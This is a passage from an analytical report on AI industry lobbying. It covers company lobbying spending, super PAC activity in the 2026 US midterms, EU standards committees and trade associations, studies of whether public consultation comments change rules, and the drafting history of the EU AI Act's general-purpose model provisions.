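| OpenAI | $2.22 million | $1.53 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI still spend less on lobbying than the older companies, but the gap is closing. Meta's total barely changed from the $5.8 million it spent in the same quarter of 2025, while OpenAI had never spent more than $1 million in a quarter before 2026. The older companies' totals also cover much more than AI, including content moderation, digital taxes and privacy (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025).

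Lobbying totals can differ even for the same companies. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a report by the watchdog POGO, put third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million. Infobae found that their filings add up to $5.79 million and attributed the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. Those differences make the companies hard to compare with each other, but they do not obviously explain why POGO's total is higher.

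A small deployer cannot compete at this level of spending. One with annual revenue of $5 million would need to spend about 31% of it to match OpenAI's lobbying in one quarter. It could pay an association to lobby for it, but there is no reliable figure for what small-business groups spend on AI lobbying, because filings list the subjects discussed without dividing the money among them.

*AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, from Bloomberg Government, found that Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. This is the closest available figure to an industry-wide total. It probably includes spending by some deployers, such as banks and hospital groups, but does not show their share.

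OpenAI's filing for the third quarter lists contacts with the Small Business Administration, as well as Congress, the White House and two departments. Its lobbying subjects that quarter included cybersecurity tests for frontier models and antitrust protection for companies that share information. The filing doesn't show whether OpenAI discussed its own interests or those of its small customers with the agency.

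Lobbying totals also don't show which side a company took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a company may list a bill without supporting or opposing every part of it, and that declared spending does not prove that any decision changed. Anthropic has supported stricter rules than several of its competitors, so adding its spending to theirs gives a poor measure of pressure for deregulation.

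### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies' executives and investors also tried to influence who would write the rules. In the 2026 midterms, two rival networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, competed to shape AI policy. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the start-up investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules.

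Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two still undecided when the story appeared, while Public First's won 10 of 17. The difference is weak evidence of which network was more persuasive, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

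White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted crypto and AI committees together and found that the side they backed had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Crypto money probably accounts for most of the losses, since the AI networks had largely avoided competitive races. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also reports that pro-AI committees struggled to turn spending into victories, while anger about data centres helped Democrats.

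Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, who had led the work on New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. The group spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores's law had already passed, so his defeat could not affect its wording. The defeat could still discourage other legislators from proposing similar laws, and comparing drafts would not reveal that kind of influence.

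But the victory also mobilised advocates of AI safety, and OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good to society. This fits Culpepper's argument that companies lose some of their advantage when the public starts paying attention.

Candidates may also oppose their backers' positions after winning. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then supported state AI regulation that the network's funders opposed. But legislators can also help their backers by blocking bills. Leading the Future's spokesman noted that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a developer that wants no federal law has to persuade far fewer senators than one that wants a law.

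Start-up investors are major donors. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million during the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). That is about 30 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, although some of the donations probably served other causes, such as cryptocurrency.

Downstream deployers hardly appear among the networks' known donors. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays a report that the AI search company Perplexity, which builds partly on other companies' models, gave Leading the Future $100,000. That is less than a thousandth of the $125 million the network said it raised in the second half of 2025. Such limited giving is consistent with Olson's prediction of free-riding.

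### Committees that write the standards

European technical standards for AI mainly concern high-risk systems, so they affect deployers more directly than most frontier rules do. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC jointly run the committee in charge, JTC 21, which doesn't publish its membership. *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation of the committee, used LinkedIn and other public sources to identify 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part.

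Of the 143 people, 54 represented corporations and 24 worked for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 came from civil society. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, in industries including telecoms, medical devices and cybersecurity. Many such companies use AI or build it into their products, so large deployers were represented. Most of the European companies had one representative and Philips had two, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

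These numbers are approximate. The Commission told the researchers that more than 200 experts were involved, so the list is incomplete. The researchers saw no reason to suspect bias in who reported their membership, but consultants have a commercial reason to advertise theirs, which could inflate their share. Consultants also don't have to disclose their clients, and some may represent developers and others deployers.

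National delegations make the strategic decisions and vote, and a multinational can increase its presence by joining the standards body of every country where it has an office. One expert recalled that people from seven countries gave very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They must present the position their national committee has agreed on, but they can influence the discussion that produces it.

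The published membership lists show a similar pattern. Industry supplied 30 of the 52 listed members of the Dutch national AI committee and more than half of the members of the French and British committees. But an officer on one national committee said that only about 20 people followed its work closely and at most five wrote standards.

To take part in standard-setting, a small firm has to pay a membership fee and travel costs and spare an employee's time. The EU funds an organisation to represent small and medium-sized enterprises in the process, but that organisation has no vote. Access can also be slow. A participant from a non-profit said it took nine months to get the documents.

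The Commission replied that industry is still in the majority but that technical standards need industry's knowledge, and that civil society is better represented on AI than in other areas of product safety. Neither point addresses the balance among companies, since a committee made up of medical-device makers would have the same industry share as one made up of model developers.

Large US technology companies were heavily represented in JTC 21 but did not fully get their way in one dispute there. According to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and its international counterpart, the companies pushed for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the quality-management standard for the AI Act. Other experts objected that it dealt with an organisation's processes, whereas the Act regulates products. The committee eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from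 it where necessary.

The companies did not get what they had asked for, but the dispute delayed work on quality management by over a year. Some interviewees suspected that the companies wanted delay, since they preferred to work at the international level. The delay could hurt small firms that were waiting for a standard to learn how to comply. But the omnibus postponed the high-risk duties partly because standards were late, so small firms that wanted more time may have benefited.

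### Interviews and news coverage

Much lobbying leaves no record, so researchers have also asked people who watch it. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews about US policy on general-purpose AI in January and February 2024. The interviewees worked in government, universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation. Four of the interviews were with European or British experts. The researchers chose interviewees for their expertise and through referrals, and did not contact anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models.

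Each interviewee saw a table of possible ways to influence policy and said which ones mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy (such as private meetings and dinners) in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. The social or technical status of company leaders and influence through the media each came up in 7. The table may have prompted some answers, and the counts don't measure how much each form of influence changed policy.

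Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. A developer might argue that regulation would help China win an AI race, or publish its own safety policy and offer it as a model for the law. Several of these channels favour developers over deployers. A developer knows things about its model that officials can't find out elsewhere, and it can fund academic research or give researchers computing power.

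The study lists deployers among the important industry actors but reports no separate results for them, and none of the interviewees' job descriptions identifies a deployer. One interviewee described a conflict between model developers and deployers, giving the shift of duties from developers to deployers as an example of regulatory capture. Wilson's client politics would predict this outcome, but the interviewee described it as a risk and did not claim that it had happened in the United States.

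The interviews give little support to Stigler's version of capture. Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered at the time. Most interviewees also did not think that companies had already captured US policy. These opinions date from early 2024, before California and New York passed their frontier AI laws. People inside the companies might also have given different answers.

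In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture from earlier literature and media reports, then looked for them in 100 news articles. The articles appeared around four events between 2023 and 2025: the AI Act trilogues and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 examples.

The most common examples were arguments about regulation, especially that it stifles innovation or creates red tape, and what the researchers call "elusion of law". Elusion includes breaking existing laws, such as copyright or privacy law, and interpreting them in contentious ways. It may show how companies treat the law, but it is not necessarily evidence that they influenced the drafting of new rules.

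News coverage is a poor sample for comparing large and small firms. Journalists are more likely to report what OpenAI's chief executive tells a minister than what a 20-person company writes to one. A study based on news coverage would therefore find more influence by famous companies even if deployers were just as active. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the study's "Big AI" category also covers companies that have both developed and deployed large-scale AI, so it can't separate the two roles. Start-ups also use the argument about red tape.

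### Who speaks for small firms

Most small firms can reach lawmakers only through an association, so it matters who funds the association and sets its policy. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought large companies may have more control over trade associations' decisions. Another said apparent industry consensus was by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to it. An association that claims to speak for thousands of firms can therefore be more valuable to a large company than another lobbyist of its own.

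The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), also known as the App Association, lobbies for start-ups and small technology firms. Bloomberg reported in September 2022 that ACT had confirmed getting more than half of its funding from Apple, which was not a member. Former employees told Bloomberg that the true share was much higher and that Apple helped shape the group's positions. ACT denied being beholden to Apple. Apple's share of the funding may have changed since then.

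ACT does not appear to have made its requests on the AI omnibus on Apple's behalf. In *Ensuring the adoption of the AI and Digital Omnibus deliver real simplification* (2026), a letter to EU lawmakers, ACT asked for a single place to report incidents and for high-risk duties to wait until standards and guidance were ready. It also wanted the AI requirements for products such as medical devices to move into the existing laws on those products, which could spare a small medical-software company from following two procedures.

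Larger companies could benefit from many of the same changes. For example, ACT supported a longer grace period for marking AI-generated content, which would help large providers of generative AI as well as small ones. The letter contains no requests for anything from model suppliers, such as better documentation or fairer contracts. Those are the subjects on which a small deployer is most likely to disagree with a large developer.

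The letter is dated 5 May 2026, three days before the negotiators' nearly final working table, which left little time for it to change anything. A match between the letter and the final law would therefore be weak evidence of influence. But ACT may have made the same requests earlier, so the timing does not prove that it had no influence.

In the United States, some of the loudest campaigns for small firms use the name "Little Tech", a term that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz popularised in a 2024 manifesto. The firm earns money when start-ups succeed, so it has an interest in keeping their costs down. But it also invests in companies that train models, and it led a large funding round for Mistral in December 2023. A rule that moved duties from model developers to their customers could help some of its companies and hurt others.

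The American Innovators Network also campaigns for Little Tech. Press reports have named Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator as its backers. At a discussion it sponsored in New York in June 2026, its adviser Cameron Onumah said start-ups felt excluded from AI policymaking and that the network wanted to give them "a voice at the table", according to Axios. His remarks describe the network's purpose but do not show who chooses its positions.

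The start-up founders at the discussion wanted different things. Some complained about having to follow different laws in 50 states, a common complaint among large developers too. Mehdi Jamei, who runs Veris AI, wanted start-ups to get access to frontier models before the public does. Dmitri Mirakyan, co-founder of Creed, thought the most valuable AI law would help people change careers. A campaign for uniform national rules would represent only some of these concerns, and it would be the easiest campaign for investors and large developers to support.

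## Consultation responses and public comments

A small firm with no trade association to represent it can still answer a public consultation. Answering costs far less than lobbying, and it leaves a written record of what the firm wanted. Researchers can then compare these requests with the rule that followed.

### How a consultation works

US federal agencies generally have to consider comments on a proposed rule before they issue the final version, and courts expect them to respond to significant ones. Agencies sometimes publish an earlier request for information, which may never lead to a rule.

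The European Commission consults at different stages too. Before it proposes a law, it may publish a discussion paper with a questionnaire. For many of the detailed regulations it adopts by itself, it publishes a complete draft and accepts comments for four weeks. Anyone can submit up to 4,000 characters and one attachment, in any of the EU's 24 official languages. Unlike a US agency, the Commission has no legal duty to respond. Some governments consult before a bill exists, as California did when it invited feedback on an expert report about frontier models.

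Questionnaires with fixed answers are the easiest to turn into data, because a researcher can average the answers. Free text takes more work, because the researcher has to decide what kind of organisation wrote each comment and extract its requests or sources. To find out whether a comment succeeded, the researcher must also compare its requests with the changes made between the draft and the final text. Recent studies use language models for much of this work and check samples by hand.

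### Who responds

Few companies respond to AI consultations, even when the subject is frontier AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. The US consultation, in February 2024, concerned models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that others can run and modify the models. It drew 326 comments, of which 241 came from individuals, 30 from firms and nine from business or trade associations.

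Microsoft's service for OpenAI models alone had over 18,000 client organisations by then. Even if all 30 firms had been downstream deployers, there would have been only about one for every 600 of those clients. Olson's theory predicts such low participation, but many of Microsoft's clients may not have cared about open weights because they rented a closed model.

Australia's 2023 consultation on responsible AI attracted more companies, which sent 106 of the 447 published submissions. Business associations sent another 30. In Colombia, the private sector sent 18 of 73 responses. Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that any of the three governments used the responses, so companies that didn't respond may have given up little influence.

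### What businesses wanted from the EU

The Commission's largest consultation on what became the AI Act ran from February to June 2020. Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith analysed the responses in *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2024). Of the 1,216 contributions, they excluded 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. The remaining 505 included 201 from companies and business associations.

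They built two scores from the questionnaire, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The first averaged six answers about how worried the respondent was, for example that AI might endanger safety or discriminate. The second averaged six answers about how important the respondent considered mandatory requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
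|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other respondents and wanted looser rules, but they still rated mandatory requirements above 4 ("important"). This makes it unlikely that companies wanted no regulation at all. However, a favourable answer in a questionnaire doesn't commit a firm to anything, and a firm that supports human oversight in general may still oppose a particular clause about it.

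Tallberg and his colleagues also compared technology companies and associations, which made up about a quarter of the business group, with other businesses. The technology group scored 0.4 points lower on concern, but the difference was only weakly significant. On strict rules it scored 4.06, compared with 4.22 for other businesses, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is the study's closest comparison of developers with deployers, but it is a rough one. A technology company may train models or build products on them, while the other group includes manufacturers, retailers and consultancies that may use AI heavily or not at all. The aerospace company Thales, for instance, complained that the consultation focused more on concerns than on opportunities. The researchers did not report results by firm size, and their data come from more than two years before ChatGPT, when hardly any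 small firms paid to use a general-purpose model.

The questionnaire could also hide the disagreement that matters most here, which is over who should comply with each requirement. It asked how important each requirement was, so the Lyon company that sells hospitals a triage tool could have marked every one "very important" because it expected its model supplier to comply, while a model developer could have given the same marks because it expected its customers to comply.

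Two master's theses tried to link the same process to its results. *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (Loehr, 2022) used computer-assisted text analysis and found that civil society groups, the smaller coalition, did better than expected. The EU adopted the Act two years later, so the thesis could not measure anyone's success in the final text.

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026) compares the 2020 consultation responses with the final Act. Industry, civil society and public authorities were each divided, so an organisation's type was a poor predictor of its views. The Act more visibly reflects ideas that respondents expressed as workable legal duties, such as who should oversee what, than broad statements about values or competitiveness. Lake attributes this to the needs of lawmaking and does not claim that particular respondents caused it.

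If Lake is right, the form of a request matters. A small deployer that asks for "affordable AI for small firms" gives a drafter little to use, while a company with a lawyer can ask that suppliers be required to disclose error rates within 30 days. Consultations would then favour firms that can afford legal drafting, even if officials treated every response fairly.

### Evidence in American comments

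Researchers have often worried that companies use comments to get the rules they want because they know more than regulators. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described one version of this, "information capture", in which well-funded participants submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over those who cannot keep up. Theories that treat lobbying as a way to supply regulators with information give reason to expect the same from AI developers.

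Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied comments submitted to US federal agencies in AI-related dockets, the files in which agencies collect documents and comments on one subject. They kept 40 dockets, from ten agencies, in which the government later published a response such as a report or guidance. After filtering, they had 2,664 comments, of which businesses submitted 709, more than any other group.

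The researchers used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then estimated how many sources each type of commenter would cite if all comments were the same length.

| Type of commenter | Citations compared with a business | Approximate number in a typical-length comment |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 times | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
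| Government bodies | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 times | 9.6 |

Businesses relied mostly on websites and cited few research articles, laws or court decisions. Universities cited research about eight times as often. Business comments contained less documented evidence than other people's, which counts against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with it. Businesses also did not cite their own work unusually often. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for over half of all self-citations, and only ten were businesses.

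These results weaken the claim that public comments give industry an information advantage, but they do not disprove it. The comparison controls for length, so it does not show who submitted the most material in total. Some of the cited websites may contain detailed technical reports. A developer that describes its own unpublished tests might cite nothing and still give the agency information that no university has. It can also share such information in a meeting.

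More citations don't make a comment balanced. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because they drew on many kinds of source. But the researchers did not record what each comment recommended, and a campaigner can cite 20 sources that all support the same position.

The trade associations cited legal sources over three times as often as individual firms did, and government documents over twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and associations may divide the work, with firms describing their experience and associations arguing in the agency's own terms. This would help a small deployer if its association shared its priorities, which is uncertain when developers belong to the same association.

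Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were under two pages. Individuals wrote most of these, and most of the rest were form letters. They also removed near-identical letters from organised campaigns, including one from the owner of a small business with clients in the entertainment industry, who feared that OpenAI and Google would get special exemptions from copyright law. These filters make sense for a study of citations, but they can exclude small firms, because a firm without policy staff would be most likely to send a short letter or use a shared template.

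The study does not measure influence. Many of the dockets never led to a regulation, so there was often no final rule to compare with the comments. A business that cited four sources might have influenced officials more than a university that cited ten.

### Whether comments change rules

Older studies of US rulemaking could examine final rules, and the first ones found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence. But *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), which analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, found that business commenters influenced the final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

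None of those rules concerned AI, and the comparison groups all businesses together. When developers and deployers want the same thing, such as a later deadline, most of the comments an agency receives may well come from businesses, and this is where Yackee and Yackee found the most influence. Their result does not show which group wins when developers and deployers disagree about who should carry a duty.

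A comment's success also depends on what the commenter requests. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important US rules, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when the commenter wanted a different policy. Agencies answered legal objections at length but rarely changed policy because of them. A small deployer that asks what a term means therefore has a better chance of success than one that wants its supplier to bear the cost, and a clarification can still be valuable to a firm without a lawyer.

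An agency's reply to comments can overstate a commenter's influence. The political scientist Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 in *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026). According to Tran and colleagues, Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court.

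Agencies have a reason to discuss a large developer's comment in detail, because the developer might sue. Comparing how often agencies mention OpenAI and small firms would then exaggerate OpenAI's influence. It is also possible to understate a developer's influence. If the developer wanted the proposal left as it was, an agency that cited its comment and changed nothing did everything it asked.

#### Matching comments to provisions

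Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, built a much larger collection of 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. They used language models to divide proposed and final rules into individual provisions, such as a duty to report an accident. They also extracted separate claims from the comments, then used a series of matching programs to link each claim to the provisions it was about.

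For provisions that the agency had modified, it took wording for the final rule directly from 10.8% of the matched comments and addressed the substance of another 11.8% in its own words. For provisions that were new in the final rule, the figures were 26% and 32%. People checked 51 of the cases that the model had labelled as direct borrowing and confirmed 80% of them.

These percentages seem to conflict with Love's result because Love started with comments that agencies had cited and looked for changes, while Spangher and colleagues started with provisions that had changed and looked for comments. In the dockets where Spangher and colleagues could compare both versions, agencies left about half of the proposed provisions unchanged, modified 8% and dropped the rest.

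The rate at which an agency borrows wording from comments can vary widely depending on which comments are counted. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 comments, 900 about provisions it keeps and 100 about provisions it modifies. If it borrows wording from 11 of those 100, the rate is 11% among comments on modified provisions and 1.1% among all comments. Both figures are correct, but only the second is close to the chance that the agency will borrow from a company's comment, as judged when the company is deciding whether to write.

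Borrowed wording is better evidence of influence than a citation, because it connects a comment to a specific change. But it doesn't identify what caused the change, since ten companies may have sent the same sentence, or the agency may have discussed it with one of them months earlier. Spangher and colleagues also treat industry as a single group, so their analysis doesn't separate developers' sentences from deployers'.

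### Meetings and success in Brussels

The Commission publishes full drafts, which gives researchers a cleaner comparison. *Does Access Mean Success?* (Logeart, 2024), a preliminary paper, covers the drafts and final texts of 482 Commission regulations from 2015 to 2023, along with 129,153 comments. Citizens wrote most of the comments. Companies wrote 2,835, business associations 2,580 and non-governmental organisations 1,141.

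Logeart measured success in two ways. The first was to search for five-word sequences that appeared both in a comment and in the parts of the text that changed. The second was to have GPT-4 list what each comment requested and what the Commission changed, then judge whether they matched. A comment counted as successful if the Commission met at least one of its requests.

The first method found that 29% of comments from identifiable organisations succeeded, and the second found 13%. Part of the gap may arise because word-matching includes words that the Commission deleted, so a company that quoted a passage to defend it could count as successful if the Commission removed the passage.

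Logeart then linked the comments to records of meetings with commissioners, their staff and the heads of Commission departments. Organisations that get meetings also tend to write longer comments, so she compared comments of similar length, language and complexity from similar kinds of organisation. The odds of success were 22–29% higher for organisations that had met these officials before the Commission adopted the regulation.

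If a comment has a 13% chance of success, raising its odds by 29% increases that chance to about 16%. This is a modest advantage, and most comments from well-connected organisations still failed.

Organisations with one to three past meetings did no better than those with none, while those with nine or more had about 50% higher odds. This evidence suggests that a 20-person deployer would gain little from one meeting with a senior official. Large deployers are in a different position, as Airbus and Google each had more than 250 meetings between 2014 and 2023, though these covered all subjects, not only AI.

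Organisations also did better if they had met officials who stayed in their jobs when a new Commission took over in 2019. Meetings held around the time of the comment had no separate effect. Logeart interprets this as suggestive evidence that lasting connections matter more than the information exchanged. An unmeasured quality, such as an organisation's reputation for accuracy, could explain some of the pattern.

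Many of the successful comments that Logeart read, especially those from companies, had won exemptions for the commenter's own sector. Relying on a large deployer's lobbying has a similar problem. The study offers little direct evidence about AI, however, because only three of the 443 regulations that Logeart lists by department came from the one responsible for digital policy.

### Scoring a deployer's success

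Most of these methods measure preference attainment. A made-up example shows how the scoring works and why it can mislead.

Suppose the Commission publishes a draft regulation that gives model suppliers 60 days to answer a customer's request for documentation. The Lyon company comments that they should have 20 days. The final regulation gives them 30. One simple score compares the company's distance from the final text with its distance from the draft:

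score = 1 − (distance from request to final text ÷ distance from request to draft)

The draft was 40 days from the company's request and the final text is 10 days from it, so the score is 1 − 10/40, or 0.75. A score of 1 would mean that the final text matched the request, and 0 that it was no closer than the draft. A developer that had asked for 90 days would score 1 − 60/30, or −1, because the rule moved away from its request.

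The company also asked that suppliers include test results in the documentation. The final text requires this, so the request scores 1. The company's third request, an exemption from record-keeping for firms with fewer than 50 employees, scores 0 because the Commission refused it. The three scores average 0.58. If the exemption mattered as much to the company as the other two requests together, the weighted average would be 0.44. Under Logeart's rule, the comment would simply count as a success.

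The small deployer scores well against the large developer on all of these measures, but it could have done so without influencing the rules. Suppose national health regulators had already told the Commission that hospitals could not wait 60 days, and had asked for 30 days and for test results. The Commission would then have made both changes even if the Lyon company had never written. The company would have had no influence but would still score 0.58, as would a competitor in Lille that wanted the same changes and sent no comment.

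The score can also fail to reflect influence. If the developer would have got its 90 days without the Lyon company's comment, the comment changed the deadline by 60 days, but the company's score for that request would still be 0.75.

Comparing draft and final texts can also miss influence that developers gain through early access to officials. Suppose officials had first planned a 15-day deadline, but the developer had persuaded them to change it to 60 days before the draft was published. If the final text set 30 days, the comparison would count this as a defeat for the developer, even though the developer had doubled the time that suppliers get. Logeart acknowledges that earlier meetings may influence the draft. Studies that start from a published draft will therefore tend to underestimate the influence of whoever reaches officials first, and meeting records suggest that this is more often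 a large company than a small one.

### Which companies the studies can tell apart

None of the studies reports separate results for companies that develop AI models and companies that build on or use them, and none gives results for small firms.

| Study | How the researchers grouped companies | Did they compare comments with the final rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith | Technology and other businesses | No |
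| Aaronson and Moreno | Firms and associations | No, but they looked for signs that governments used the comments |
| Tran and colleagues | Firms and associations | No |
| Yackee and Yackee | Business and non-business | Yes |
| Love | Singled out well-resourced groups | Yes |
| Spangher and colleagues | Industry as one group | Yes |
| Logeart | Companies and associations | Yes |

Love, who considers resources, comes closest to a comparison by size. Logeart had data on the size of each organisation but left them out because the data were employee counts, which would make BusinessEurope, one of the most active lobby groups in Brussels, a small organisation.

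The existing comments could provide better data without a new consultation. Tran and colleagues sorted commenters by official industry codes, which can separate a hospital from a software company. The codes are less useful for separating a start-up that rents a model from the developer that trained it, since both may count as software companies. To tell those two apart, somebody would have to look up what each company behind the 709 business comments does.

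## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, 2021 to 2023

The AI Act's duties could fall on the company that makes a general-purpose model, on the firm that builds on it, or on both. Between April 2021 and December 2023, the EU's institutions took several positions on this. Companies lobbied over each one, and leaked drafts, published letters and freedom-of-information requests show much of what they wanted before each change.

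### How process tracing works

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single decision. A researcher reconstructs the decision step by step, works out what should have happened along the way if each possible explanation were true, and checks whether it did.

Suppose the Lyon company claims that its March letter made officials add a duty on suppliers to hand over test results. If the February draft already contained the duty, the claim is false. If the duty first appeared in April, the claim could be true, but a hospital association may have asked for the same thing. An email in which an official pastes the company's sentence into the draft would be close to proof, but lobbying rarely leaves such evidence. Political scientists call the check on dates a "hoop test", because an explanation must pass it to remain possible, and they call evidence like the email a "smoking gun".

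Wang (2025) applied this method to the Act in an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, and concluded that small European firms did more to change the final text than large American developers did. The thesis is a useful guide to the drafts, but it makes mistakes, such as describing the Act's computing threshold as operations per second when it is a total number of operations. Its central claim also rests mainly on Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which both trained their own models.

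Wang's comparison of the drafts, together with press reports from the time, gives this sequence:

| Date | Text | Duties on the maker of a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | None specific to such models |
| November 2021 | Council draft under Slovenia | None, unless the Act covers the system's intended use |
| June 2022 | Council draft under France | Some high-risk requirements, unless the maker rules out all high-risk uses |
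| December 2022 | Council position | Requirements to follow later, in a form the Commission would decide |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Risk, data and documentation duties for "foundation models", whatever their use |
| November 2023 | Commission compromise | Documentation, with heavier duties above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Documentation and a summary of training data, with heavier duties above 10²⁵ FLOP |

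### The Council's drafts, 2021 to 2022

The Commission's proposal regulated AI systems according to their purpose. A firm that sold a tool for screening job applicants would have had to meet the duties for high-risk systems, while the maker of the model inside it would have had no duties. Minutes that Schyns obtained show that the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI, because the Act would regulate only high-risk uses. In July 2021, Microsoft's lobbyists met the head of the department responsible for the Act and discussed the Act's possible impact on start-ups and small firms.

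France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, proposed duties for makers of general-purpose systems that were lighter than the full high-risk duties and would have let makers check their own compliance. Google objected that the draft "completely shifts the burden" to the makers. In a July 2022 paper to the Commission, it argued that a general-purpose system was not high-risk in itself and that its maker could hardly meet the requirements in practice. Google wanted the requirements to fall on the firm that adapted a system to a high-risk use. According to Wang, Google was willing to keep technical documentation and give information to downstream firms.

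The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, asked for the opposite. In *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, published during the same debate, it called on makers of cutting-edge models to make them comply with EU requirements, as far as possible, before selling them. The alliance argued that a small firm renting a model could not do this work itself. Without access to the training data, the firm could not meet the Act's data rules. It also could not write full technical documentation for a model it had not built, or guarantee that the maker had managed risks and quality properly.

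The alliance also argued that compliance would be cheaper if the model's maker handled it. If 300 firms built on one model and each paid €20,000 to repeat the same test, they would spend €6 million in total. The maker could run the test once for €20,000. This saving applies only to risks that are the same in every product. For example, the maker could not test how well a hospital tool sorts patients without knowing about the tool.

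Over 50 small and medium-sized firms signed the alliance's open letter on the Act. That is about one for every 900 firms in its network, so the letter is weak evidence of how many of those firms had an opinion.

Other associations claimed to speak for small firms. In September 2022, BSA, a software association Microsoft created in 1988, circulated a letter urging the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. The alliance's secretary general told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some firms in its network to sign, and that the alliance had advised them not to. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors included Google, Microsoft and Meta, did sign. It said its positions came from consulting its member associations, and pointed out that many European start-ups would also face the proposed duties.

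Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, the Council's next chair, that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. The US government sent the Czechs a paper with similar objections. In December 2022 the Council adopted a position that kept the principle that makers of general-purpose AI should have duties, but left the details to a later Commission decision, which would follow a consultation and an impact assessment.

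The large developers had asked for an exclusion but got a delay of about a year and a half. Their lobbying is a plausible cause, because the text moved closer to their position soon after they lobbied. However, some governments had already opposed covering general-purpose AI when the Council discussed it in May 2022, and the minutes do not show whether companies had persuaded them.

### Parliament's tougher text

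OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before the Council adopted its position. By March 2023, Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, objected that this would make many harmless activities high-risk. In March, Microsoft told the Commission that rules should focus on applications, not on the technology. OpenAI had made the same argument before ChatGPT's release.

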